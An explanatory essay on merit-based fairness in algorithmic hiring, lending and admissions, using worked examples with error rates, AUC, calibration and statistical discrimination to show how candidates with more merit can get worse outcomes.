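# Merit-based fairness in algorithmic decisions: how people with more merit get worse outcomes

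## What a decision system knows about merit

Merit-based fairness is a family of views about how to allocate scarce things, such as jobs, loans, university places and medical care. These views share the principle that a candidate with less merit should not get more than one with more merit. Merit means the quality that ought to decide the allocation, and it differs from one decision to the next. Many institutions now use algorithms to score and rank candidates, and the results can violate the principle even when nobody intends it.

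Suppose two people apply for a job, one with a grade average of 3.9 on the American four-point scale and the other with 3.8. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) uses such a pair to show that a small difference in evidence does little to establish who has more merit. To apply merit-based fairness, the employer's system would have to know which applicant would do the job better. It has only their averages, which come from grades that teachers gave earlier and for another purpose. Hiring the 3.9 candidate is fair in this sense only if that candidate would do better work than the other.

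### Merit, and why it stays out of sight

Merit can be a qualification that a person already has, a need (as in disaster relief), or something the person will do in future. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) gives examples from several fields. A bank may care about the probability that a borrower repays, a judge setting bail about further police encounters, a university about future grades, and a medical provider about the risk of chronic illness. None of these decision makers can look up the outcome, because it has not happened yet.

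Present qualities are hardly easier to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) class teacher effectiveness and socioeconomic status as unobservable constructs, which we can only infer from observable facts by making assumptions. Even measuring height requires assumptions. Errors from reading a ruler tend to average out over many measurements. But the heights people report on dating sites are too large on average, and men exaggerate more often and by more than women, so collecting more profiles would not correct the error.

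If merit were visible, there would be much less to argue about. In Kasy's hiring model, every employee costs the same wage *w* and brings in an amount *M*, which is the employee's merit. An employer who could see *M* would hire everyone whose *M* exceeds *w* or, with only one place to fill, the candidate with the highest *M*. Choosing anyone else would cost the employer money and violate merit-based fairness. Singh and colleagues likewise argue that when merit is visible, ranking people by merit is both fair and best for the decision maker.

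But the employer sees only features *X*, such as grades and test scores. The most profitable policy left is to work out *m(X)*, the average merit of people with those features, and to hire when *m(X)* exceeds *w*. Two candidates with identical features then get identical treatment, however much their merits differ. (Kasy also objects to the principle itself, on the ground that merit in this sense is just the employer's interest under another name.)

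### From merit to outcome

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes an automated decision in terms of three spaces. The construct space holds the qualities one would like to base the decision on, the observed space holds what one can measure, and the decision space holds the outcomes. In the paper's admissions example, a college cares about applicants' grit, sees their answers to a survey about grit, and admits or rejects them.

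*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives a toy example of a hiring committee that wants good employees and knows two facts about each applicant, a college grade average and an interview score.

The committee first chooses the quality of interest. It can choose one that is too narrow, as a college would if it looked only for academic promise when it also wants students who contribute to the community.

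The label is the outcome on record for people the firm hired earlier. Barocas and colleagues suggest using the average performance review after two years. A review can depart from merit because it depends on who writes it. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which pools 132 samples, puts agreement between supervisors at .65 overall (.57 for managerial jobs and .68 for others), where 1 would be perfect agreement. The overall figure is usually taken to mean that about a third of the variation in one supervisor's ratings is specific to that supervisor or due to chance. Supervisors can also agree because they share a prejudice, which an agreement statistic would not reveal. In addition, a firm has reviews only of the people it hired. Other fields use their own stand-ins, such as arrests for crimes or health spending for medical need.

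The system then takes in facts about a new applicant, called features. A feature may be only loosely related to merit, or may mean different things for different people. Grade averages have both problems. *Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) pooled 114 samples and found a correlation of .21 between academic performance and job performance, after correcting for error in the measures of job performance. This means grades account for about 4% of the variation in job performance. The correlation rises into the .30s and .40s for courses closely related to the future job, and grades also predict better in samples from a single university or major.

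One likely reason is that the same grade average can mean different things in different places and years. Rinard's *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026) reports that 30% of students in Harvard philosophy courses got A's in 2015–16 and 66% did ten years later. From fall 2027, the college will cap A grades in most undergraduate courses at 20% of students plus four, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026). Even with the cap, an A will not mean the same thing in every class, because the formula allows 24 A's in a class of 100 and six in a class of ten.

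When merit means need, a bad feature can cost people money they depend on. Jacobs and Wallach recount a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

The training data is a table of past employees' features and labels. It might have 500 rows, each with one person's grades, interview score and later review. A learning algorithm searches for the formula that best predicts the label from the features, and that formula is the model. In the toy system, it is a weighted sum of the two features. The model can depart from merit because the 500 people are a chance sample. If only 20 of them belong to some minority, the model's predictions about that minority are based on little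 data.

The model gives a new applicant a score, such as a 70% chance of a good review. The score is in effect an average over people who share the applicant's features, so it misses whatever sets the applicant apart from them. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a highly skilled driver who owns a bright red sports car. An insurer that looks only at the car's model and colour will base its price on owners of such cars as a group. Data on how the person drives would help, but the insurer could use them only by comparing this driver with others who drive similarly.

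Last, a threshold turns the score into a decision, such as hiring candidates who score 60% or above and rejecting the rest. A model with a threshold is a classifier, which sorts cases into classes, as a spam filter sorts email. If the number of places is fixed, the system can instead rank candidates by score and take them from the top. With either method, a trivial difference in score can decide who gets a job. If a manager then overrules the ranking, the outcome also depends on the manager's errors.

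The committee should not necessarily go back to intuition. An interviewer cannot see merit either, and Barocas and colleagues point out that statistical methods tend to beat even experienced experts at decisions from noisy evidence. Friedler and colleagues show that guaranteeing similar outcomes for people with similar merit requires the very strong assumption that the measured features reproduce the true qualities with almost no distortion. They call this assumption "what you see is what you get". The harder problem is that nobody can test it directly, because the true qualities are unobservable.

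### Counting correct and mistaken decisions

Suppose 100 people apply, 50 of them would do the job well, and a classifier accepts 45.

| | Would do the job well | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 true positives | 5 false positives |
| Rejected | 10 false negatives | 45 true negatives |

"Positive" and "negative" refer to the classifier's decision, and "true" and "false" to whether the decision was correct. The true positive rate is the share of qualified candidates whom the classifier accepts, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified candidates whom it accepts, here 5 out of 50, or 10%. In lending, analysts often call a default the positive case instead, so a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the bank turns away.

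The ten qualified people who were rejected each did worse than the five unqualified people who were accepted, which makes 50 pairs in which the candidate with less merit got the better outcome. Raising the threshold usually removes some false positives and adds false negatives. If both errors are equally bad for the decision maker, the best threshold for a score that gives the true probability of success is 50%. If hiring an unqualified person is worse than rejecting a qualified one, the best threshold is higher. This calculation leaves out the harm of rejection to the candidate.

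Overall rates can hide large differences between groups, including protected groups, which the law shields from discrimination. In the United States, the protected categories include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. Suppose 40 of the 50 qualified applicants are men and ten are women, and the classifier accepts 36 of the men and four of the women. The overall true positive rate is still 80%, but it is 90% for men and 40% for women. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data may not help, because many other features correlate slightly with sex and a model can combine them to infer it.

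A score of 70% is calibrated if 70% of the candidates who receive it turn out to be qualified. The score doesn't show which candidates those are, so Barocas and colleagues warn against reading a calibrated score as one individual's probability. Calibrated scores can also contain almost no information. If a system gave all 100 applicants in the example a score of 50%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since half of the applicants are qualified, but useless for choosing among them.

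A score can be calibrated for a whole pool but not within groups. If equal numbers of men and women score 70%, and 80% of those men and 60% of those women are qualified, then 70% of them overall are qualified, as the score predicts. In practice, ordinary training often produces scores that are close to calibrated within groups too. When Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to classify incomes in US census data from California, Texas and Florida, its scores were nearly calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. But calibration is always checked against the label, so a hiring score that predicts reviews accurately on average carries over whatever is wrong with the reviews.

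### A spread of possible merits

A single score leaves out much of the uncertainty about a candidate's merit. A probability distribution over merit describes it more fully by giving a probability to each level of merit the candidate might have, for example a 20% chance of poor work, 50% of adequate work and 30% of excellent work. One can picture it as a plot of how a thousand past applicants with the same record later did. The posterior merit distribution is the distribution after accounting for the evidence about all the candidates. For Singh and colleagues, grades and recommendation letters matter only through their effect on this distribution.

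A system that estimates merit needs a starting value before it has any evidence. EVAAS, a commercial system widely used in American schools, estimates teachers' effectiveness from changes in their students' test scores. According to Jacobs and Wallach, it starts every teacher at the state or district average and moves the estimate only as evidence accumulates. An excellent teacher with few students on record will therefore tend to get an estimate near the average. Uncertainty can also link candidates to one another. If two applicants took the same leniently graded class, evidence of the leniency lowers the estimate for both.

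As a rough calculation for the two job applicants, assume that grade averages in the applicant pool have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 0.4 points, that grades and job performance jointly follow a bell curve, and that they correlate at .21, as Van Iddekinge and colleagues found. The applicants' gap of 0.1 points is then a quarter of a standard deviation in grades, which predicts a gap of 0.21 × 0.25, or about 0.05 standard deviations, in performance. Individual performance varies around the predicted value by almost a full standard deviation, so the two applicants' distributions of likely performance overlap almost completely.

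The 3.9 candidate has about a 51.5% chance of being the better worker. With a correlation of .40, which is in the range for closely job-related courses, the chance is 53%. At the lower correlation, even when the other candidate has a 3.1, the one with a 3.9 would be the better worker only 62% of the time.

An employer who always hires the candidate with the higher average would thus pick the weaker worker in 48 or 49 of every 100 pairs like the original one. The 3.8 candidate would never get the job, despite having a 48.5% chance of being the better worker. Singh and colleagues regard choosing a 3.91 over a 3.90 as essentially random tie-breaking, though by a rule that is easy to defend.

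## What counts as giving a better-qualified person a worse outcome

If the 3.8 candidate would have done better work, hiring the 3.9 candidate gave the person with more merit the worse outcome, and the pair is a reversal. But the employer's evidence, though weak, favoured the 3.9 candidate, and it seems harsh to judge the choice by facts that nobody had. So it helps to have two definitions, one based on true merit and one based on the evidence.

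### Realised and expected-merit reversals

A realised reversal is a pair of candidates in which the one with more true merit gets the worse outcome. An expected-merit reversal is a pair in which the one with the higher average merit, given the available evidence, gets the worse outcome.

Neither definition covers candidates of equal merit. Singh and colleagues start from the stricter principle that B should get more than A only if B has more merit. With 300 equally qualified applicants for 200 jobs, every choice of whom to hire violates that principle, though none creates a reversal.

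A decision can produce many realised-merit reversals even if it produces no expected-merit reversals. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs. A calibrated score gives half of them a 60% chance of doing the job well and the other half a 50% chance, so 60 people in the first group and 50 in the second would do it well. The employer hires everyone in the first group, so nobody gets a job ahead of a person with higher expected merit. But 40 of the people hired would not do the job well, while 50 of the people rejected would.

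Yet the employer has hired 40 unqualified people and rejected 50 qualified ones, which makes 40 × 50 = 2,000 realised reversals. In another 60 × 50 = 3,000 pairs, the qualified person was hired and the unqualified person was rejected. So when a qualified and an unqualified applicant got different outcomes, the unqualified one got the job in 40% of pairs. No other choice based on these scores would do better on average.

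An expected-merit reversal can also happen without a realised one. A manager commits an expected-merit reversal by passing over an applicant with a 60% chance of being qualified for one with a 50% chance. If the two applicants' merits are independent, there is a 30% chance that only the rejected applicant is qualified, which would make this a realised reversal too. There is a 20% chance that only the chosen applicant is qualified, and a 50% chance that both or neither are.

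An employer can also easily avoid expected-merit reversals by knowing very little about applicants. An employer who collects no evidence expects the same merit from everyone, so even choosing at random would produce no reversals. An auditor who looks for expected-merit reversals should therefore also ask what evidence the employer could have collected.

### Counting reversed pairs

When merit and decisions are both yes/no, the share of realised reversals follows from two error rates. Suppose *Q* candidates are qualified and *U* are not, so there are *Q* × *U* pairs of one qualified and one unqualified candidate. A reversal requires two mistakes, a rejection of the qualified one and an acceptance of the unqualified one. The number of qualified candidates who miss out is *Q* times the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. The number of unqualified candidates who get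 in is *U* times the false positive rate. Multiplying the two numbers and dividing by *Q* × *U* gives

share of pairs reversed = false negative rate × false positive rate.

For example, an employer might have 200 places and 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. If it gives 140 places to qualified people and 60 to unqualified people, 60 qualified people miss out. The false negative rate is 60/200, or 30%, and the false positive rate is 60/800, or 7.5%. Their product is 2.25%. The 160,000 pairs of one qualified and one unqualified applicant break down as follows.

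| Qualified person | Unqualified person | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | Rejected | 140 × 740 = 103,600 | 64.75% |
| Hired | Hired | 140 × 60 = 8,400 | 5.25% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 60 × 740 = 44,400 | 27.75% |
| Rejected | Hired | 60 × 60 = 3,600 | 2.25% |

The employer decided correctly on 880 of the 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 88%. Drawing 200 names at random would reverse about 16% of pairs, about seven times the employer's rate. But the employer's reversals all fall on the same 60 people, almost a third of the qualified applicants. Each of them was rejected while 60 less qualified people got a job.

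Accuracy alone doesn't determine the number of reversals. An employer who hired only 80 people, all of them qualified, would also be right about 880 applicants but would reverse no pairs. Rejecting everyone would also avoid reversals, with 80% accuracy. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing ways to fill a fixed number of places. If there are as many places as qualified candidates, each bad hire displaces a qualified person, and the number of reversed pairs is the number of bad hires squared. Cutting bad hires from 60 to 30 would cut reversals from 3,600 to 900.

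### Reversals among scores

When a system gives scores, one can count the pairs of people that the scores put in the wrong order. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, explain the area under the ROC curve (AUC) more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen qualified candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ordering has an AUC of 1, and a score unrelated to merit has an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two qualified candidates score 90 and 60, and three unqualified candidates score 70, 60 and 20. Of the six pairs, four are in the right order, one is in the wrong order (60 against 70)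 and one is a tie, so the AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

One minus the AUC is the share of pairs in the wrong order plus half the share of ties, so many ties can make it much larger than the share of pairs in the wrong order. If we treat the 1,000 hiring decisions above as scores of one and zero, 2.25% of the pairs are in the wrong order and 33% are ties, so one minus the AUC is 2.25% + 16.5% = 18.75%. Counting half of the ties makes sense if someone will later break them at random, but here two rejected applicants both go without a job.

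Some papers count ties differently. *FairPOT* (2025), which proposes a way to adjust scores for fairness, defines the AUC with credit only for strictly higher scores, which would raise one minus the AUC in the hiring example to 35.25%. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) mentions a rarer, "optimistic" convention that gives ties full credit. Under that convention, one minus the AUC is 2.25%, the true share of reversals. Anyone who wants to work out the share of reversals from a published AUC should check how many ties there were and how they were counted.

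Weak evidence leads to many reversals. Gneiting and Walz simulated 400 cases with three features, which had correlations of .8, .5 and .2 with the outcome. They counted a case as positive if its outcome was at least one standard deviation above the mean, or in about the top sixth. The AUCs were .91, .72 and .61, so the weakest feature put 39% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order. Its correlation with the outcome is close to the .21 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found between grades and job performance.

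When merit comes in degrees, one can compare every pair of candidates with unequal merit instead of dividing candidates into qualified and unqualified. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, ranking applicants by grades puts the person with less merit first in about 43% of these pairs if the correlation between grades and merit is .21, and in about 37% if it is .40.

An overall AUC can also hide who suffers the reversals. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on data about American defendants from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Merit here means not reoffending. The model had similar AUCs within each group, .737 for Black defendants and .701 for white defendants.

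The results were very different for pairs of one Black and one white defendant. A white defendant who did not reoffend got a better score than a Black defendant who did in 81.3% of pairs, but a Black defendant who did not reoffend got a better score than a white defendant who did in only 60.4%. So the person with more merit did not get the better score in about 40% of pairs when that person was Black, and in about 19% when that person was white. The model was well calibrated for both groups. A second method, which trains directly on the order of pairs, had almost the same gap.

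### An axiom for two candidates

These measures count reversals after the fact. Singh and colleagues propose a rule for the moment of decision, when the decision maker has only probabilities. If the evidence gives a probability of ρ that A's merit equals or exceeds B's, a fair policy must give A an outcome at least as good as B's with a probability of at least ρ. They call this an axiom and do not try to prove it. As uncertainty shrinks, the rule becomes the ordinary principle of merit-based fairness.

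By the earlier calculation, the 3.9 candidate had a 51.5% chance of being the better worker, so the axiom requires at least a 51.5% chance of the job for that candidate and at least 48.5% for the 3.8 candidate. With one job to fill, the employer has to hold a lottery with exactly these odds. Always hiring the 3.9 candidate creates no expected-merit reversals, but it violates the axiom. For longer lists, Singh and colleagues extend the idea to φ-fairness, which ties each candidate's chance of a top place to the probability that they deserve one.

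The lottery produces more realised reversals than always hiring the candidate who is more likely to be better. Suppose that in 100 pairs of candidates, A is the better worker 80 times, but nobody can tell which 80. An employer who always hires A commits 20 reversals. An employer who follows the axiom hires A with 80% probability. On average, B then gets the job in 16 of the 80 pairs where A is better, and A gets it in 16 of the 20 pairs where B is better, for a total of 32 reversals.

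The lottery changes who bears the mistakes. If A is always hired, B loses all 20 times that B is better. Under the axiom, B wins four of those times, but also wins in 16 pairs where A is better. Someone who only wants as few reversals as possible should reject it. The axiom appeals to people who think that a candidate with a real chance of being the best should have a real chance of getting the job.

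The axiom and expected merit can also disagree about which candidate to favour. Singh and colleagues describe a choice between a safe candidate, whose merit is certainly 1, and a risky candidate, who has a 1% chance of very high merit and otherwise has none. If the high value is 200, the risky candidate has an expected merit of 2, but the axiom allows them at most a 1% chance of being chosen. Choosing the safe candidate is then an expected-merit reversal, while choosing the risky one leads to a realised reversal 99% of the time.

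This looks like a problem for funding agencies that want to support risky research. Singh and colleagues reply that such an agency has defined merit badly. If it mainly wants work that changes a field, merit should be the probability of producing such work, for example the probability of attracting more than 100,000 citations over the next century. The riskier proposal may well have more merit by that definition. I think this reply works only if the agency defines merit before it sees the applicants, since otherwise it could redefine merit to justify almost any choice.

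### Similar treatment and higher grades

Two other ideas of fairness sound much like a ban on reversals. One of them is individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define as treating similar people similarly. It starts from a measure of how far apart two people are for the task at hand, which a regulator might supply. If *d(x, y)* is the distance between persons *x* and *y*, and *M(x)* is the list of probabilities of each outcome for *x*, the rule is

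*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*,

where *D* is the distance between two such lists. In a yes/no decision, with the simplest choice of *D*, two people's chances of acceptance may differ by no more than the distance between them.

The rule limits how much two people's chances can differ, but not whose chance is higher. Suppose one loan applicant has an 80% chance of repaying and another has a 50% chance, and the distance between them is 0.3. A bank can give the safer applicant a 40% chance of a loan and the riskier one a 60% chance and still satisfy the rule, because those chances differ by only 0.2. Dwork and colleagues point out that the same measure of creditworthiness could suit both an advertiser looking for people with good credit and one looking for people with poor credit. Giving everyone the same chance also always satisfies the rule, though the random draw will then produce many cases in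 which a less-qualified person gets a loan and a better-qualified person doesn't.

Conversely, a system can avoid reversals and still violate individual fairness. If a college could observe merit and admitted everyone above 70 points, nobody would lose a place to a weaker candidate, but applicants with 69.9 and 70.1 points would get opposite results. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) defines meritocratic fairness to require both comparable outcomes for the similarly qualified and priority for the better qualified, and a sharp cut-off meets only the second requirement.

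The other idea is that a higher grade should never hurt an applicant. In *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, Cole and Williamson (2019) call a score monotonically fair if raising any input where more is better would never lower the score and changing an applicant's protected group would never raise it.

Models can break this rule without anyone intending it. Cole and Williamson simulated admissions with a majority and a minority group, in which future performance rose almost in step with a test result. A model trained only to pick the best performers gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of admission. Adding a penalty for unequal admission rates reduced the ratio to 1.13, but people with test results between 0.9 and 4.0 then had a lower chance of admission than people with a result of 0.9. A model that could never lower the chance as the result rose reached a ratio of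 1.11.

Because merit rose with the test result in this simulation, the monotone model also prevented many reversals. In other settings, a higher result can indicate less merit. *Meritocracy in the Face of Group Inequality* (Sethi and Somanathan, 2018) models people who differ in ability and in access to good schools and other resources. Ability and resources both raise the training a person can acquire. A selector sees this training, but performance depends on both training and ability.

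In their example, resources affect training so much that people with high resources and low ability get more training than people with high ability and low resources, even though they would perform worse. Out of 1,000 people, 60 have high ability and high resources, 140 have only high resources, 240 have only high ability, and 560 have neither. A selector who fills 100 places from the highest training level down takes the 60 and then 40 of the 140. More training never hurts anyone, but each of those 40 gets a place ahead of 240 people who would perform better, which makes 9,600 reversals.

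Selecting the best performers would require skipping the second-highest training level and taking 40 people from the third. This would satisfy meritocratic fairness in the online learning literature, which compares candidates by expected merit rather than raw inputs. But people at the second level could then improve their chances by getting less training, and Sethi and Somanathan show that some would. So there is a practical case for monotone rules even where they cause reversals.

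### Candidates from different fields

All of this assumes that we can place any two candidates on one scale of merit. Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, consider a department that can hire three professors from any subfield. Citation counts and the style of recommendation letters differ so much between subfields that comparing them directly would be misleading. Kearns and colleagues therefore define merit as a candidate's rank within their own population, which is the share of people in the same subfield whom the candidate surpasses. A historian at the 95th percentile of historians has more merit than a physicist at the 90th percentile of physicists.

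With this definition, reversals make sense again, but it assumes that the 90th percentile of every field is equally good. If one field attracts stronger people, the ranks won't show it. The department also sees only this year's applicants, not the whole field. If ten people drawn at random from a field apply, there is an 11% chance that all of them are below the field's 80th percentile.

Kearns and colleagues distinguish three standards by how much a candidate could know and still accept the process as fair. Ex-post fairness applies to the final result and forbids choosing anyone over a candidate with more merit. No algorithm can guarantee this from a sample of applicants. Ex-interim fairness requires that, given this year's applicants, a candidate with less merit never has a better chance of selection than one with more. Ex-ante fairness requires this only on average over the other applicants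 who might have applied.

If every field has the same number of applicants, the department can satisfy the ex-ante standard by choosing the applicants who rank highest in their own pools. The ex-interim standard is far stricter. To meet it exactly, the department would have to choose among all applicants at random, because any preference might favour someone who is actually weaker.

Relaxing the fairness requirement slightly makes a big difference. Kearns and colleagues let a weaker candidate's chance of selection exceed a stronger one's by a limited proportion, such as 10%. Their algorithm converts the ranks into scores, adds random noise and takes the top candidates. The resulting loss in quality shrinks towards zero as the pools grow, so it is likely to be larger for a department with ten applicants per field than for a large university admissions office.

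### Candidates whose merit depends on the team

Ranking people individually doesn't show who has more merit when a person's value depends on who else is chosen. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an employer hiring two engineers from among Alice, Bob, Carlos and David. Alice and Bob together are worth 2 to the employer, Alice and Carlos are worth 1, and Carlos and David are worth 1. Every other selection is worth nothing. Bob therefore has more merit than Carlos if the other hire is Alice, but less if it is David.

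Kleine Buening and colleagues measure merit by expected marginal contribution. Take each set of people that the employer's policy might select, work out how much its value would change if the candidate joined, and average these changes using the policy's probabilities. In symbols, candidate *i* has the merit

Σ *π(S)* [*U(S + i)* − *U(S)*],

where *π(S)* is the probability that the policy selects the set *S* and *U* is the set's value. A candidate who is already in *S* adds nothing to it.

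A candidate's merit therefore depends on the policy. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit in game theory, corresponds to a policy that treats all candidates alike, and it gives both Bob and Carlos a merit of zero. Under a policy that chooses with equal probability among all sets of candidates except those that include David but not Alice, Bob's merit is 1/12 and Carlos's is −1/12. Hiring Carlos over Bob therefore gives a better-qualified person a worse outcome under the second calculation but not under the first.

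Kleine Buening and colleagues call a policy meritocratic if it passes two tests. Swap stability requires that if one candidate has a higher chance of being chosen than another, choosing only the first is worth at least as much as choosing only the second, with the policy for everyone else unchanged. Local stability requires that there is no candidate whom the policy could always include to raise its expected value.

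Always hiring Carlos and David passes the test, even though Alice and Bob are worth twice as much as a team. Replacing one person at a time never improves the team, since Alice and Carlos are also worth only 1 and Alice and David are worth nothing. Alice could fairly complain that the employer should have considered a different team, but comparing her with any one other person wouldn't support the complaint. Counting reversed pairs can therefore miss an injustice when people's contributions depend on one another.

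Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the idea on college admissions. They built a simulator from application and exam records from 2017 to 2020 for a five-year master's programme at a Norwegian university. It generated 5,000 past students and 200 new applicants, and the model learned to predict exam results from the past students. The simulated faculty wanted good results in all three of the programme's compulsory courses, so a student added more value by being strong in a subject where the other admitted students were weak. Each admission also carried a small penalty.

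The measure of departures from swap stability reflects how severe each reversal is, unlike a count of reversed pairs. For each pair in the wrong order, it multiplies the difference in the candidates' chances by the value lost. Averaged over five runs, methods that could decide on each applicant separately came close to meeting both tests and achieved the highest value. Requiring men's and women's admission rates to be within ten percentage points of each other lowered the value and increased the departures from swap stability.

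Even without the requirement on admission rates, a policy that applied one formula to everyone's high-school grades achieved far less value than separate decisions and departed heavily from swap stability. These were simulated students at a single programme, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real admissions. But a fixed formula is limited here because it gives an applicant the same score whether or not the class already has plenty of similar students.

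## Uncertainty about merit, shared and uneven

Reversals can happen even when the model is unbiased. The employer who filled 100 jobs from 200 applicants had calibrated scores and still caused many reversals. Calibration requires only that errors about individuals cancel out on average, so calibrated scores can still rank two people in the wrong order.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Singh and colleagues trace uncertainty about merit to three sources:

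- The training data is a random sample. This problem shrinks as a firm collects more records.
- The features are partly random. An applicant may sleep badly before a test or have a generous teacher. Records about other people do little to correct this, but testing the same applicant again helps.
- Merit itself may depend on events that have not happened yet. A new employee may get a good manager or a bad one, or fall ill. No evidence available on the day of the decision can remove this uncertainty.

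### How many pairs end up in the wrong order

Together, these errors limit the correlation between scores and merit, and that correlation determines how many pairs are in the wrong order. Suppose merit and scores jointly follow a bell curve with correlation *r*, and pick two candidates at random. Let *X* be the difference in their merits and *Y* the difference in their scores, each in units of its own standard deviation. *X* and *Y* then also have correlation *r*, so

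*Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z*,

where *Z* is noise that follows the same bell curve as *X* and is independent of it. The pair is in the wrong order if *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, since one candidate then has more merit and the other has the higher score.

To find how often this happens, plot each pair as a point, with *X* on the horizontal axis and *Z* on the vertical. The cloud of points is equally dense in every direction, so the share of points in a wedge with its tip at the centre is the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. One line through the centre separates pairs in which the first candidate has more merit from pairs in which the second does. Another line does the same for scores. The angle between the lines is arccos(*r*), and the reversals fill the two opposite wedges between them. Their share is therefore 2 arccos(*r*)/2π, which is the same as

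reversal rate = 1/2 − arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Correlation between score and merit | Share of variation in merit explained | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 4.5% |

A hiring test whose scores had a 0.7 correlation with merit would be excellent, but it would still put a quarter of pairs of applicants in the wrong order. Recalibrating the scores would not help if everyone's score is equally reliable, because the best prediction of merit then rises with the score and so ranks people in the same order.

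Most of the reversals involve people with similar scores. If the correlation between score and merit is 0.7, the candidate with the lower score has more merit in 43% of pairs whose scores are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. This share falls to 24% for a gap of one standard deviation and 8% for a gap of two.

Collecting more evidence reduces reversals, but each new piece helps less than the last. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) models a college that combines several features, each equal to merit plus an independent random error. If each error varies as much as merit does, the model's formula implies a reversal rate of 25% with one feature, 15% with four and 10% with nine. Extra features help less when they share errors, such as the effect of attending a lenient school, as real features often do. Chance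 events after the decision also limit how far reversals can fall. If these events account for 20% of the variation in merit, even perfect knowledge of everything else leaves 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

### The pull toward a group's average

So far, the uncertainty has been the same for every candidate, but in practice decision makers often know more about some groups than others. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, call this differential variance. They give the example of college recruiters, who may judge applicants from their own country's schools more accurately than applicants from abroad. Firms also have less experience judging women for top executive jobs because few women have held them, and only one woman ran a top-40 French company between 2016 and 2020.

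Suppose two groups take a test, and both have an average merit of 50. The test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in merit. It is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The best estimate of a candidate's merit is

estimate = group average + reliability × (score − group average).

A candidate from group B who scores 65 has an estimated merit of 50 + 0.4 × 15 = 56. A candidate from group A who scores 60 has an estimated merit of 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58. A college that wants the highest expected merit will therefore choose the group A candidate, although the group B candidate scored five points higher. It would choose the group B candidate only if they scored more than 70.

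The college has no prejudice against group B in this example, and its estimates are correct on average. A high score on an unreliable test is more likely to be luck, so the college relies more on the group's average, which it knew before the test. Choosing the group A candidate avoids an expected-merit reversal. But if merit has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, there is a 41% chance that the candidate who scored 65 is better, in which case the choice leads to a realised reversal.

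Economists call this statistical discrimination: treating people differently because their group is informative about something the decision maker cannot see. As Emelianov and colleagues recount, Edmund Phelps used the idea in 1972 to explain racial inequality in wages. In his model, employers pay workers the productivity they expect from a test result, but the test is less precise for one race. Workers of that race with high results therefore earn less than other workers with the same results.

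Patty and Penn, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, distinguish Phelps's theory from one that Kenneth Arrow published in 1973. Phelps's theory starts from a real difference between groups, either in average merit or in how well the evidence reflects it. In Arrow's theory, the groups start out identical, but employers expect less of one group. Members of that group then have little reason to invest in skills, and the low expectation comes true.

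Patty and Penn also give a hiring example that shows how harsh the effect can be. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified. Out of 100 men, 40 who are qualified and 10 who are not pass a test, so a man who passes is 80% likely to be qualified. Out of 100 women, 30 who are qualified and 20 who are not pass, so a woman who passes is 60% likely to be qualified. The employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 2 from an unqualified one, so it expects to gain only from hiring someone who is more than two-thirds likely to be qualified. It therefore hires all 50 men who passed and no women.

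Ten unqualified men are hired and all 50 qualified women are rejected, which makes 500 reversals between the groups, all in men's favor. If the loss from a bad hire were 1 instead of 2, the cut-off would be 50%, and the employer would hire everyone who passed. A modest difference in the test's reliability can therefore exclude an entire group when the cut-off falls between the two groups' chances of being qualified after passing.

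### Who gains and who loses

An unreliable test hurts only some people in the group it measures less well. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the college in the earlier example, and it admits everyone with an estimated merit above 60. Applicants then need a test score above 62.5 in group A and above 75 in group B. The college admits 132 people from group A and 57 from group B. An applicant's chance of admission depends on true merit as follows.

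| True merit | Chance in group A | Chance in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 60 | 31% | 11% |
| 70 | 93% | 34% |
| 80 | nearly 100% | 66% |

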